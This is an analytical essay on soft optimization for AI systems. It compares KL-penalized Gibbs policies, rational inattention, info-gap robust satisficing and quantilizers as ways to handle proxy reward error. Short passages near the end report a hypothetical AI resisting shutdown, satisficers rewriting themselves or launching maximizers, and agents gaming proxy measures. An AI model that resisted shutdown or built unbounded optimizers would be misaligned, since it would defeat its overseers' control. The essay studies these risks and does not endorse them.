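A decision-maker who trusts the proxy completely may still have a reason not to maximize it fully, because finding the best action takes effort. The other standard derivation of the Gibbs policy assumes that the proxy U equals true value V and uses the KL penalty to represent this effort, rather than to guard against error in the proxy.

### Ortega and Braun's axioms

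Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, treat deliberation as narrowing down a set of possibilities. They make three assumptions about what this costs:

- **Probability.** The cost of narrowing a set B to a part A depends only on the probability of A given B.
- **Additivity.** Narrowing in two steps costs as much as narrowing in one.
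- **Order.** The less probable the part, the higher the cost.

Probabilities multiply across steps while costs add, so the cost function must satisfy f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). Given the third assumption, the only solutions are f(p) = −β log p with β > 0. In their physical example, pushing a gas molecule into a fraction p of a box's volume takes work proportional to −log p. The constant β depends on the device, since turning a train around takes more work than turning over a coin.

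An agent that starts with the habits π0 and ends with the policy π incurs a penalty of β log(π(x)/π0(x)) for each action x. The average penalty over π is β KL(π‖π0). The agent therefore maximizes expected proxy minus β KL(π‖π0), and the Gibbs policy is optimal. β is the penalty per unit of information, measured in units of value. With β = 1 in the running example, the penalty is 4.61 for switching from π0 to always playing d and 1.19 for switching to the Gibbs policy.

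An earlier paper, Ortega and Braun's *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), derives the same formula from assumptions about choices instead of costs. It assumes that an agent chooses better options more often, that only differences in utility matter, and that these differences add up. A gain in utility then equals β times the logarithm of a choice probability. An option the agent never chooses therefore has a utility of minus infinity, so any agent with finite utilities randomizes by definition. These axioms describe agents that randomize, but they don't show that an agent able to identify the best action should ever choose another.

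This explanation also risks an infinite regress, because weighing utility against the effort of thinking is itself a problem to think about, and usually a harder one than the original. Ortega and colleagues respond that the agent never solves the penalized problem. It tries to maximize utility, runs out of resources at some unpredictable point and acts on what it has found. Only an outside observer sees a trade-off between utility and information. This answer does not apply to developers who train a language model with a KL penalty. They optimize the penalized objective explicitly, and they have to run the base model as well to calculate the penalty, which adds computation.

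### Rational inattention

Rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, is a related theory in economics. A decision-maker does not know the payoffs of its options but can learn about them at a cost. It chooses what to learn, receives a signal, and then takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The cost is λ times the mutual information between the payoffs and the action, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

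Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, prove that when the payoffs are v, the decision-maker takes action i with probability

P(i given v) = P0(i) exp(v(i)/λ) / Σ P0(j) exp(v(j)/λ).

This is a Gibbs policy with λ in place of β. The default P0(i) is the probability of choosing i, averaged over all the payoffs the decision-maker might face. Mutual information is the average KL divergence of the choice probabilities from this default. While π0 is given in advance, the decision-maker chooses P0 to maximize the average of λ log Σ P0(i) exp(v(i)/λ).

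*Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) illustrates the theory with an employer deciding whether to hire an applicant. Suppose hiring a good applicant gains 0.5 and hiring a bad one loses 0.5, compared with hiring nobody.

| Price λ | Prior chance that the applicant is good | Default probability of hiring | Hires a good applicant | Hires a bad applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
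| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.30 |

In the third row, the employer hires everyone without gathering any information, because it would cost more than it is worth. In the last row, a lower information cost changes both the employer's responsiveness and the default.

Rational inattention gives less support to soft optimization than the formula appears to. Once the signal arrives, the decision-maker plays the best action given what it knows, so the randomness comes from noisy signals rather than deliberate randomization. If the payoffs never vary, as with the fixed scores of a, b, c and d, the best default is to play d every time. The divergence from that default is zero, so the penalty has no effect. A KL penalty produces a soft policy in the running example only because π0 is fixed rather than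 optimized.

### What each rationale recommends

| | Processing costs | Proxy error |
|---|---|---|
| What π0 stands for | A habit or starting point | A region where the proxy is trusted |
| If computation gets cheaper | Lower β | Keep β the same |
| If evidence shows the proxy to be more accurate | Keep β the same | Lower β |
| If exact maximization is free | Maximize | Hold back while errors remain possible |

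The two readings of π0 imply different choices of base distribution. If π0 is a habit, the best π0 already picks the action with the highest proxy score, because the agent then has nothing left to work out. If π0 marks where the proxy is reliable, it should give d little probability until someone has checked what d does.

Habits also change with use. Suppose an agent with β = 1 treats each new policy as the starting point for its next decision. The probability of d then rises from 0.01 to 0.35, 0.94 and 0.997 over three rounds. This updating makes sense if the penalty measures effort, since the agent need not repeat work it has already done. It fails as a hedge because playing d more often does not make d's score more accurate unless someone measures the results and corrects the proxy.

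In both cost theories, regularization disappears when computation is free. Under Matějka and McKay's theorem, a decision-maker with λ = 0 picks the action with the highest payoff, and Ortega and Braun recover ordinary maximization as the cost of information goes to zero. For someone hedging against proxy error, β depends on the evidence. For example, if sampling noise were the only error, β would shrink in proportion to 1/√n under the PAC-Bayes argument, regardless of the computer's speed.

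### A fast computer with a poorly validated proxy

Suppose a computer can score all four actions with very little computation, so that the information-processing cost is 0.01 per unit of information. The designer has checked the proxy against only 50 outcomes drawn from π0, and none came from d.

Processing costs alone imply β = 0.01, at which the computer plays d almost every time. If d is really worth −10, this policy is worth about −10 too. A designer worried about proxy error might choose β = 2, which lowers the probability of d to 0.07. If d is worth −10, that policy is worth 0.19. This is less than the 0.58 from following π0, but it avoids most of the loss.

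The advice reverses when the computer is slow and the proxy has been thoroughly tested. Processing costs might then justify β = 2, but proxy error would not, because the agent would usually miss d even though nobody doubts that d is best.

Both reasons can apply at once. If they share the same π0, the guaranteed value after processing costs is

expected proxy − (β_cost + β_error) KL(π‖π0),

so the two coefficients add up, here to 2.01. A computer ten times as fast would reduce the total only to 2.001. Better validation could remove most of it.

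Rational inattention does not escape this problem, although it allows the decision-maker to be uncertain about payoffs. If v stands for true value, the decision-maker chooses well when information is easy to get, but the theory assumes that the information can be obtained with enough effort. Maćkowiak and colleagues give Sims's example of a prospector who can find out whether there is oil only by drilling a test well. A faster computer makes U easier to process, but it does not reveal what people would think of d, so V remains as uncertain as before. A rationally inattentive agent would then act on its expected values and, as with Bayesian correction, would have no reason to randomize.

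### One theory or two?

The KL penalty also has an adversarial dual, in which an imaginary opponent alters the rewards. Ortega and Lee conclude from this that agents who randomize are protecting themselves from bad outcomes, and that this is how they express their information limits. If so, the processing-cost and proxy-error explanations are two descriptions of the same theory.

The case for this view is strong as long as β and π0 stay fixed, because both readings then give the same objective, policy and value. The individual terms also match. With β = 1, the information term under the Gibbs policy subtracts 3.56 for d and adds 1.44 for a, exactly the amounts by which the adversary lowers d's reward and raises a's. Nobody could tell from the agent's choices in this one problem whether it was saving effort or hedging.

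Information-processing costs and proxy error can also change together. A chess program's quick evaluation of a position is a proxy for the result of searching further. More computation reduces the proxy's error, so a faster machine justifies a smaller β whether β reflects processing costs or uncertainty about the proxy. This works because the program could in principle calculate the position's true value itself.

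Information-processing costs do not explain regularization when the missing information is about what people want, since even a fast computer can lack that information. The duality proves that two objectives are equal for each β, but it does not determine which facts should set β. Those facts depend on whether the rationale is processing costs or reward uncertainty. Other convex penalties also have adversarial duals, including the quadratic risk penalty that investors use, which has nothing to do with computation.

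Ortega and Braun's own framework separates the two considerations, using one parameter on the agent's actions for limited resources and another on the environment's responses for distrust of the model. Ortega and colleagues use the second to explain a well-known experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, in which people choose between a box with a known mix of black and white balls and a box with an unknown mix. Most bet on the known box whichever colour wins, which no single prior over the unknown box's contents can explain. Their model explains it by letting an adversary influence those contents, regardless of the agent's resources for deliberation.

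For the fast computer, this framework sets the penalty on computation to zero and keeps the distrust. Against the adversary considered earlier, who could tilt each action's reward separately with a penalty of θ = 5, the agent always chooses c. It avoids the highest-scoring action without randomizing, so separating the two parameters preserves the caution but removes the Gibbs policy.

### Does KL measure the cost of computation?

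Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that it is not known how information costs relate to standard measures such as running time and memory. The thermodynamic argument does not settle the question either, because the physical minimum energy at room temperature, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per unit of information, is far too small to explain a noticeable β.

Their search model takes the logarithm of the expected number of draws as the cost. A searcher who pays the same price k for every draw from π0 should behave differently. If it accepts the first action in the top fraction q, it needs 1/q draws on average, and its net value is

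expected proxy − k/q.

Taylor's argument gives a quantilizer the same guarantee, with the base distribution's hidden cost in place of the cost of a draw. At a cost of 0.15 per draw, the best rule is therefore again the quantilizer with q = 0.2, which accepts only c or d. Information-processing costs can thus explain quantilizers too, and the Gibbs policy depends on the cost being logarithmic in effort.

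Ortega and Braun argue that 1/β acts like a number of draws. They prove that the best of n draws and a Gibbs policy with β = 1/n become exponentially close as n grows. But for large n both almost always choose the best option, so they would converge even if they were otherwise very different. In the running example, the best of ten draws is d about one time in ten, while the Gibbs policy with β = 0.1 plays d almost every time.

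Another objection is that KL divergence is infinite if the agent adopts an action that π0 never plays, however easy that action is to find. It also does not account for how similar actions are, so a tiny adjustment to a habit can be penalized as much as a complete change. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) illustrates the infinite-divergence problem and instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) derives a broader family of costs and treats the KL-type cost as a possible baseline when the decision process imposes no constraints of its own.

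Experiments on human perception count against mutual information as a general measure of information-processing cost. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a 1977 study in which people made larger errors when a signal appeared in an unusual place, although mutual information predicts that how likely the place is should not matter. In later experiments, people judged how many balls they saw. Telling 49 from 51 was much harder than telling 10 from 90, but mutual information assigns both tasks the same cost.

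Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that the measure suits situations where people can ask exactly the question they want, such as which colour is more common. They add that many predictions do not depend on the measure. For example, most theories of costly information predict that people respond more to payoffs when the stakes are higher, so evidence for that prediction supports costly attention in general but not the KL formula in particular.

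Unlike these experiments, Xu and colleagues' summarization experiment concerns the KL penalties that developers use on language models. Removing the penalty ruined the results with an ordinary reward model but improved them slightly with a pessimistic one. Computation was about equally demanding in both cases, so the need for a penalty depended on the errors in the proxy.

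## Robust satisficing and info-gap decision theory

A decision-maker can also limit optimization by satisficing, which means aiming for a target. Herbert Simon proposed satisficing in the 1950s because people have a limited capacity to process information, so someone with unlimited capacity should still maximize. *What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) argues that often no amount of computation can supply the missing information, and that people should then choose the option that stays acceptable under the widest range of errors in their estimates. The paper calls this robust satisficing and proposes it as a standard of rational choice rather than a shortcut.

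### How info-gap theory ranks options

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap decision theory, which makes the idea precise. It needs a best estimate, a required level of value r, and a family of nested sets of possible errors. Each set has a size α. The set of size zero contains only the best estimate, and every larger set contains the smaller ones. The robustness of an option x is

max{α : V(x) ≥ r for every possibility in the set of size α},

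or zero if x misses the requirement even at the best estimate. The rule is to choose the option with the greatest robustness. It uses no probabilities and assumes no limit on how large the true error may be.

Suppose option A has an estimated value of 10 and may lose up to 4 for each unit of α, while option B has an estimated value of 7 and may lose up to 1. Their worst values are 10 − 4α and 7 − α, so their robustness is (10 − r)/4 and 7 − r.

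| Required value r | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | B |
| 5 | 1.25 | 2 | B |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 6.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 | A |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | A |

*When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (Ben-Haim, 2016) describes three general properties that the table illustrates. First, requiring more value reduces robustness. Second, an option has no robustness if the decision-maker requires its full estimated value, so requiring 10 from A leaves no margin for error. Third, the robustness curves of two options can cross, as they do here at r = 6, and the better choice then depends on the required value.

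If A and B lost value at the same rate, A would be more robust at every requirement below 10, and robust satisficing would select the option with the highest estimate. In a model of this kind, the rule departs from maximizing the estimate only when the errors of some options grow faster than those of others.

### The case for robust satisficing

Schwartz and colleagues use the example of a student choosing a college. The usual advice is to score each college on what matters, weight the scores and pick the highest total. But the scores may be wrong, and so may the weights, because a seventeen-year-old's interests change. To assign probabilities to all these errors, the student would have to make up most of the probabilities. The student can still ask how much could go wrong before a college became unsatisfactory. If Brown has three field biologists and Swarthmore has one, more of them can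 leave Brown before the student regrets choosing it. The student can make this comparison without estimating how likely anyone is to leave.

They make a similar point about saving for retirement. The investments with the highest expected return may not be the ones that will produce a million dollars under the widest range of conditions. Robustness can also separate options that look equally good. Several excellent colleges, for example, may have nearly the same estimated value but differ greatly in how good they remain if things go wrong.

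In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine robust satisficing as a rule for long-term policy. They focus on Robust Decision Making, a method from the RAND Corporation that simulates policies in many possible futures. One early application compared carbon taxes and technology subsidies across 1,611 combinations of assumptions. The intuitive case for robust satisficing is that the best policy under a single best-guess probability distribution might be catastrophic under others that fit the evidence just as well. Maximin over those distributions is too cautious, because it considers only the most pessimistic one. A robust satisficer instead prefers the policy that is acceptable under the largest share of the distributions.

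Measuring that share seems to require a probability distribution over the distributions, which is the kind of precision that robust satisficers say they lack. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest in reply that if the right response to weak evidence is to hold a set of distributions, then no single member of the set is the correct one, so the share of members under which an option does well enough is not a probability of anything. They admit that this reply does not work when robustness means doing well in a large share of possible futures, since exactly one future will happen. Info-gap theory avoids counting futures because it compares sets by their size α, but it needs a best estimate at their centre.

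Mogensen and Thorstad also use voting theory to explain why a robust policy should be acceptable under many distributions instead of optimal under many. Suppose that a carbon tax is optimal under 40 per cent of the distributions, and combining the tax with a subsidy is optimal under 60 per cent. If analysts list two versions of the combined policy, each optimal under 30 per cent, the tax is optimal under more distributions than either version, although it ranks last under most distributions. If policies are instead compared by the number of distributions under which they exceed a fixed threshold, listing extra versions does no harm. This argument requires an absolute threshold, but Robust Decision Making usually measures regret, so adding an option can change which of the others count as satisfactory. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that voting methods without a threshold might be better still.

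### Is it maximin around a bad estimate?

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has criticized info-gap theory since 2006. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, proves that info-gap's decision rule is a case of maximin. In the maximin game, the decision-maker chooses an option and a set size α, and nature chooses the worst possibility in that set. The payoff is α if the option still meets the requirement and 0 otherwise. The maximin choice is the most robust option, paired with the largest α it can tolerate. *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* adds that info-gap robustness is equivalent to the radius of stability, an established measure.

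Ben-Haim (2010) replies that the two rules can recommend different choices. Suppose the decision-maker believes that α may be as large as 2 and requires a value of 6.5. Ordinary maximin selects B, whose worst value is 5, over A, whose worst value is 2. Neither option can guarantee 6.5, but A reaches it for all errors up to 0.875 and B only up to 0.5, so the robust satisficer selects A. An observer could still describe this choice as maximin by supposing that the decision-maker expected smaller errors, but a decision-maker who believes that errors may reach 2 cannot change that belief just to make maximin select A.

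Both claims are correct because they concern different payoffs. Sniedovich's game maximizes tolerable error, while ordinary maximin maximizes value at a fixed level of error. The example also shows that robust satisficing is not always the more cautious rule. Choosing A makes sense if all values below 6.5 are equally useless, but not if a value of 2 would be much worse than a value of 5.

Sniedovich's other, more damaging objection is that the info-gap ranking depends only on the neighbourhood of the best estimate, which may be badly wrong when uncertainty is severe. Once a set is large enough to include a failure for every option, adding more distant possibilities doesn't change the ranking. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009) describes a case where the supposedly more robust option fails over most of the possible range. In a simple version, the unknown quantity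 is estimated to be 0. Plan X works only if the true value lies between −2 and 2, and plan Y works everywhere except between 1 and 1.1. Info-gap theory ranks X above Y because X has a robustness of 2 and Y has a robustness of 1.

The choice can also be sensitive to the estimate. In Sniedovich's investment example, two securities have estimated values of 16 and 14 per unit, the requirement is 10, and the squared errors may sum to at most α². The most robust portfolio has 60 per cent in the first security. That share would be 80 per cent if the estimates were 18 and 12, and zero if they were 10 and 20.

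Ben-Haim answers that the sets usually expand without limit, so the analysis is not local, and that nobody has to believe the estimate. On his account, the analysis measures how wrong the estimate can be before the decision fails. That describes robustness fairly, but it does not help with plans X and Y, because robustness ignores everything beyond the first failure. The ranking is useful only if values near the estimate are more credible than distant ones. Hayes, Barry and colleagues object in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (2013) that such appeals to plausibility are ad hoc and contradict the theory's premise (quoted in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, 2013). They ask users to explain why the method should work in their particular case. For a proxy reward, users would have to give some reason to think the proxy is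 roughly right for the actions under consideration.

### Choosing the target and the scale of errors

Since the curves for A and B cross, anyone free to choose the requirement can obtain either answer. Ben-Haim replies that the requirement often comes from outside, for example from a law or the need to break even. People may know what they need much better than they know how wrong their estimates are. This is plausible for a pension but less so for a reward model, whose scores have no natural zero when it learns from comparisons. A developer could instead require an improvement over the base distribution π0, which in the running example would mean a value above 0.73.

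The scale of the errors is harder to defend. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 100 past observations include c 19 times and d once, and that their average outcomes, 2 for c and 5 for d, are the proxy scores. If the error for an action observed n times grows in proportion to 1/√n, then d is more robust than c at a requirement of 1.5. If it grows in proportion to 1/n, c is more robust. Statistics favours 1/√n for sampling noise, but that justification relies on probability and doesn't cover systematic errors in the proxy.

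Ben-Haim's theorems on the probability of success show why the scale matters. Under certain conditions, the more robust option is also more likely to meet the requirement, even if nobody knows the probabilities. This holds, for example, if the errors of A and B are normal with standard deviations of 4 and 1, equal to their rates of loss. A then has an 89 per cent chance of reaching 5, and B has a 98 per cent chance. At a requirement of 6.5, the chances are 81 and 69 per cent, so A is now both more robust and more likely to succeed. But if the true standard deviations are 1 for A and 4 for B, A is almost certain to reach 5 and B has only a 69 per cent chance, although B is still the more robust option at that requirement.

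Ben-Haim acknowledges that the more robust of two options is not always the more likely to succeed. He suggests that selection could give agents suitable uncertainty sets without their knowing the probabilities, because agents whose sets match their environment survive more often. That may explain how animals forage, but it helps little with a decision that nobody has faced before.

A related complaint is that the rule does not use probabilities even when people have them. Suppose experience shows that α is below 1 in 99 cases out of 100. In all of those cases, A's worst value is higher than B's, yet the rule selects B for any requirement below 6. Schwartz and colleagues reply that people should use Bayesian methods when they trust a probability distribution. Info-gap theory can also include a partly trusted distribution by treating it as the best estimate and surrounding it with sets of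 alternative distributions.

### Robust satisficing in operations research

Long, Sim and Zhou develop this last idea in *Robust Satisficing*. The decision-maker starts with the distribution observed in the data and sets a target somewhat below the best expected value attainable under it. The rule then selects the option with the smallest k such that, for every other distribution,

expected value ≥ target − k × distance from the observed distribution.

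The number k measures fragility, the largest shortfall from the target per unit of error. Unlike info-gap robustness, it accounts for losses after an option first misses the target. If A and B lose 4 and 1 per unit of error without limit, their fragilities are 4 and 1. Minimizing k therefore selects B at a target of 6.5, where info-gap theory selects A. It selects A only for targets above 7, which B misses even without error.

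If KL divergence measures the distance, k plays the same role as the coefficient θ in Hansen and Sargent's adversarial model. The target then determines θ, which the decision-maker would otherwise have to choose directly. Suppose again that c is worth exactly 2, while d is worth −10 with probability 0.1 and 5 otherwise. For a target of 2 or less, the rule always plays c. For a target of 2.5, θ is about 11.3 and the rule plays d with probability 0.61. Randomizing between c and d helps for the same reason as in Hansen and Sargent's model. For targets between about 2.8 and 3.5, the rule always plays d, and no policy can reach a target above 3.5.

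*The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* applies robust satisficing to rewards that depend partly on predictions from a linear model. Its subtitle, "Predict, Optimize, Satisfice, then Fortify", lists the steps in order. The method sets its target relative to the optimum under the predictions rather than adopting that optimum as the final decision.

Robust satisficing also extends to sequences of decisions. Technion's *Ecological and Environmental Economics*, a list of info-gap research, includes a 2013 paper by Schapaugh and Tyre on Markov decision processes in conservation, where managers rarely know accurately how their actions change an ecosystem. Small errors in such estimates compound over time. Suppose one plan gives a species an estimated 98 per cent chance of surviving each year, but the true figure may be lower by up to 2 percentage points per unit of α. Another plan gives an estimated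 95 per cent, with a possible shortfall of half a point per unit. If managers require at least an even chance of survival over ten years, the second plan is more robust because it meets the requirement up to an α of about 3.4, compared with 2.3 for the first. Over twenty years, only the first plan can meet the requirement, since the second falls short even if its estimate is correct.

### A target compared with a base distribution

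Robust satisficing does not need a base distribution, so it places no general limit on how much likelier an action becomes than under π0. It also has no need for lotteries when the error of each option can grow independently. A policy that plays A with probability w has robustness

(w(10 − r) + (1 − w)(7 − r)) / (4w + (1 − w)),

which always lies between the robustness of A and that of B. Mixing can help when the errors share a common limit, as in Sniedovich's 60–40 portfolio.

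A satisficer that is indifferent between adequate options may still choose d, which meets every threshold that c meets. Mogensen and Thorstad avoid a similar problem, choosing a needlessly inferior option, by treating robust adequacy as necessary but not sufficient, so other considerations can decide among the options that pass. Ranking options by robustness also removes the indifference, but it counts against d only if the model assigns d larger errors. If all actions have equal errors, d is the most robust choice.

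The base distribution can supply the missing information about errors. Suppose, as in the argument for quantilizers, that the proxy omits a cost whose average under π0 is at most α. If a policy π makes no action more than M times as likely as π0 does, with M as small as possible, its worst-case value is its expected proxy minus αM. Its robustness is therefore

(expected proxy − r)/M = Σ (π(x)/M)(U(x) − r).

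Since π(x)/M never exceeds π0(x), this sum is largest when π(x)/M equals π0(x) for every action that scores above r and zero for every action that scores below it. The most robust policy is the satisficer that draws actions from π0 and takes the first that scores above r. With r = 1.5, it matches the quantilizer with q = 0.2 and still meets the requirement if the average hidden cost under π0 is at most 0.13. The decision-maker has to specify how much value is enough, but does not need to know how large the hidden cost is.

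## Is soft optimization a decision rule or a stopgap?

Knowing how a proxy can go wrong seems to be a reason to correct its scores and then maximize the corrected scores. On this view, soft optimization is a stopgap for people who have not finished modelling the proxy's errors. The argument has three premises:

- **Probabilities.** The decision-maker can represent its uncertainty about the proxy's error as a probability distribution.
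- **Expected value.** A rational decision-maker chooses the policy with the highest expected true value under that distribution.
- **Feasibility.** The decision-maker can calculate that expected value, at least approximately.

If all three hold, the decision-maker should choose the action with the highest corrected score and never needs to randomize. Xu and colleagues' summarization experiment fits this view, since the KL penalty became unnecessary once the reward model was trained to be pessimistic.

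The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong extends the argument to worst-case rules in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. Anyone who maximizes the minimum over several candidate value functions needs a good reason to expect this to work. Armstrong argues that the same reason can be included in a Bayesian average, which can also weigh protection from bad outcomes against other gains. In the running example, someone might refuse action d because it could be worth −10 instead of 5. If they give this a probability of 0.3, expected value also favours c. If they give it a probability of 0.01, d has an expected value of 4.85, and choosing c instead gives up 2.85.

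### Errors that nobody foresaw

A probability distribution covers only the errors that someone included in it. Armstrong accepts that Goodhart's law remains a problem when key variables are missing, and describes a maximizer that reduces true utility to zero by sacrificing a value that isn't on its list.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes an AI system whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is unsure which colour that is, but its best guess is blue. It resists being shut down because that would stop it from making paperclips of any colour. The system is uncertain about human values, but all its hypotheses wrongly assume that humans want the universe filled with paperclips.

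One repair is to reserve some probability for errors that nobody has thought of. This does not change the choice by itself. If every action has a 5 per cent chance of an unforeseen loss of 100, every corrected score falls by 5 and d is still the best action. But if the chance is 5 per cent for d and only 1 per cent for c, because people have more experience with c, then d's score falls to 0 and c's to 1. The reserve therefore helps only if the decision-maker has some idea where unforeseen errors are more likely. An action's rarity under the base distribution π0 is one plausible sign.

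Taylor's argument for quantilizers uses π0 in a similar way, since it relies only on the average hidden cost under π0, which is 0.15 in the running example. But a Bayesian can use this average too. Suppose that exactly one of the four actions has a hidden cost, and that each is equally likely to be that action. The cost would be 15 if the action were d and 0.79 if it were c.

| Policy | Average true value | Worst case |
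|---|---|---|
| Always d | 1.25 | −10 |
| Always c | 1.80 | 1.21 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 1.78 | 1.40 |

The Bayesian always plays c. The quantilizer does less than 0.03 worse than the Bayesian on average and 0.19 better in the worst case. So a decision-maker can assign probabilities without knowing how an error arises, and in this example the choice of method makes little difference.

### When the probabilities are arbitrary

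Nothing in the example supports equal probabilities, though they are convenient. If the probability that d carries the cost were below about 0.21, with the rest divided equally among the other actions, d would be the best choice. Few people could defend 0.25 over 0.2. The difference can matter, because always playing c gives up 1.7 if the right probability is 0.1, while always playing d gives up 2.8 if it is 0.4.

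A decision-maker who thinks choosing any one distribution would be arbitrary can use a worst-case rule instead, but this also requires modelling choices. For example, the best q is 0.2 if the average hidden cost under π0 is 0.15, but 0.5 if it is 0.3. The base distribution is also a choice, and Cohen and colleagues show that a model that imitates trusted people can be a poor base distribution.

These inputs may still be easier to defend than a probability that d is harmful, because the average cost under π0 concerns behaviour with a track record, while people have rarely tried d. This advantage disappears if the record is short or the costs take years to appear.

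Maier and colleagues raise the deeper objection that even a single person rarely has a coherent utility function. They cite experiments in which people systematically violate the axioms of expected utility theory. If true value has no consistent numerical scale, its expected value is undefined. Part of the case for stopping early still holds, because Neth's Actual Balance condition requires only a ranking of states.

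One could reply that a rational agent doesn't have to write down a utility function. If its preferences satisfy the axioms, theorems guarantee that it acts as if it were maximizing one. Neth answers that this gives very little guidance, because an AI system could satisfy every axiom and still kill everyone.

### What a full model would cost

Neth also describes a dilemma that challenges the feasibility premise. A utility function broad enough to capture everything people value is too complicated to write down, while one narrow enough to use is only a proxy. Applying decision theory to real problems therefore usually means maximizing a proxy.

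Neth's measure of the loss from maximizing the proxy also shows how much a better model is worth. In the earlier example of happiness and beauty, the highest possible true value is 6.64, and maximizing happiness alone gives 4.25. If the only alternative is to maximize the proxy, it is therefore worth giving up as much as about 2.4 in true value to find and maximize the true utility function.

Early stopping changes this comparison. From the starting point (3, 3), true value can reach 6.58 before it begins to fall. That peak is only 0.06 below the best possible state, so a full model would add at most 0.06 for someone who could stop there, and a stopgap can be worth keeping permanently. But stopping there requires noticing when true value starts to fall, which may be almost as hard as measuring it.

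### Is a corrected proxy just another proxy?

The AI researcher Abram Demski once held that Bayesian reasoning defeats the form of Goodhart's law in which a proxy equals true value plus noise. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), a response to Armstrong, Demski withdraws this claim and asks whether averaging several candidate utility functions just produces another function that is not quite right. If so, Yudkowsky's worry about corrected scores also applies to the average, and each further correction will produce another proxy.

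A commenter on the post replies that averaging does help with one kind of error, where a measure correlates with true value but doesn't track its causes. Acting on a real cause tends to raise all the measures, while gaming one of them raises only that one. With five equally weighted measures, an exploit that adds 10 to one measure adds only 2 to the average. Averaging doesn't help if all the measures omit the same thing.

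Whether the regress is harmful depends on which errors each correction removes. If every correction halves the largest remaining error, it also halves the upper bound on the loss from maximizing, so the problem gradually disappears. But suppose a correction fixes 9,999 of every 10,000 options and leaves the other badly overrated. A maximizer that searches 100,000 options will find about ten overrated options and choose one. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 and a uniform base distribution samples from the top 1,000 options, so it picks an overrated one about one time in a hundred.

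A defender of maximization could also include this fact in the model and treat extreme scores as a warning, but that works only if the agent knows roughly how often its corrections fail.

Marklund and colleagues prove a result that applies even to a proxy that is already corrected, so that each outcome's score equals its expected true value given the proxy. In their simplest model, outcomes are either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0). Suppose that 1 per cent of outcomes are safe, that a capable agent can bring about one outcome in a million, and that any policy picked without knowledge of the environment or of V has a 90 per cent chance of a safe outcome. For a maximizer to have even a 50 per cent chance of a safe outcome, the proxy must carry at least 2.3 million bits of information about V. The number is so large because the designer fixes the proxy before knowing which outcomes the agent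 can reach, so the proxy has to identify safe outcomes for about a million contingencies, at about 2.3 bits each.

The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting similar outcomes share a value, but they argue that a group of similar outcomes would be about as hard to reach as a single one. If a capable agent could reach any given group half the time, the bound would be less than five bits.

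The theorem also does not refute the case for maximizing expected value. If the corrected proxy contains no information, it scores every outcome at 0.01, and the agent expects and gets 0.01. But the agent has ignored evidence. Uninformed policies usually lead to safe outcomes, so if such a policy leads to an outcome, that is strong evidence that the outcome is safe. An agent that used this evidence would get at least 0.9. A penalty for moving away from uninformed policies uses the same evidence more crudely.

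### Would a soft agent stay soft?

Another objection is that an agent with a soft goal may have a reason to create a maximizer. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) considers a satisficer that accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a target. A maximizer with the same opportunities obtains at least as much expected utility, so if the satisficer can easily rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer may be the simplest way to reach its target.

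This shows that the satisficer may become a maximizer, but not that it must. A commenter supplied a case where it must. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she refuses them, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. If she rewrites herself as a maximizer, she will refuse the 9, which raises her expected total to 9 and meets her target.

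The example depends on the definition of a satisficer. With a target of 8.5, Sally has no reason to change. If she could choose a whole strategy in advance, she could plan to refuse the 9 without rewriting herself, although she would then act like a maximizer. If she maximizes a utility function that stops rising at 9 paperclips, both strategies are worth 8.5 to her. Armstrong agrees that such an agent has no need to change, but points out that it is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function.

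Commenters also note that a satisficer that cannot change its own code might build a separate maximizer, which could keep going after the satisficer reached its target. As with quantilizers, staying near π0 guards against this only if π0 rarely does it. Suppose the running example has a fifth action, which launches a program that always plays d. If π0 launches it one time in a thousand, the Gibbs policy with β = 1 launches it about 3 per cent of the time. If π0 launches it one time in twenty, the Gibbs policy launches it 65 per cent of the time. The KL penalty depends on how rarely π0 launches the program, not on how hard the program then optimizes. This is a weakness for coding agents, whose ordinary work may include running optimizers.

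### The designer's choice of rule

A designer can aim to maximize expected true value without building an agent that calculates it. *The Cluelessness Objection* makes a similar distinction in ethics, where utilitarians may promote expected value best by following heuristics instead of calculating the odds of every outcome. The question of which rule a designer should give an agent is therefore separate from what would be rational for the agent given its own beliefs, since the designer may doubt beliefs that the agent holds with confidence.

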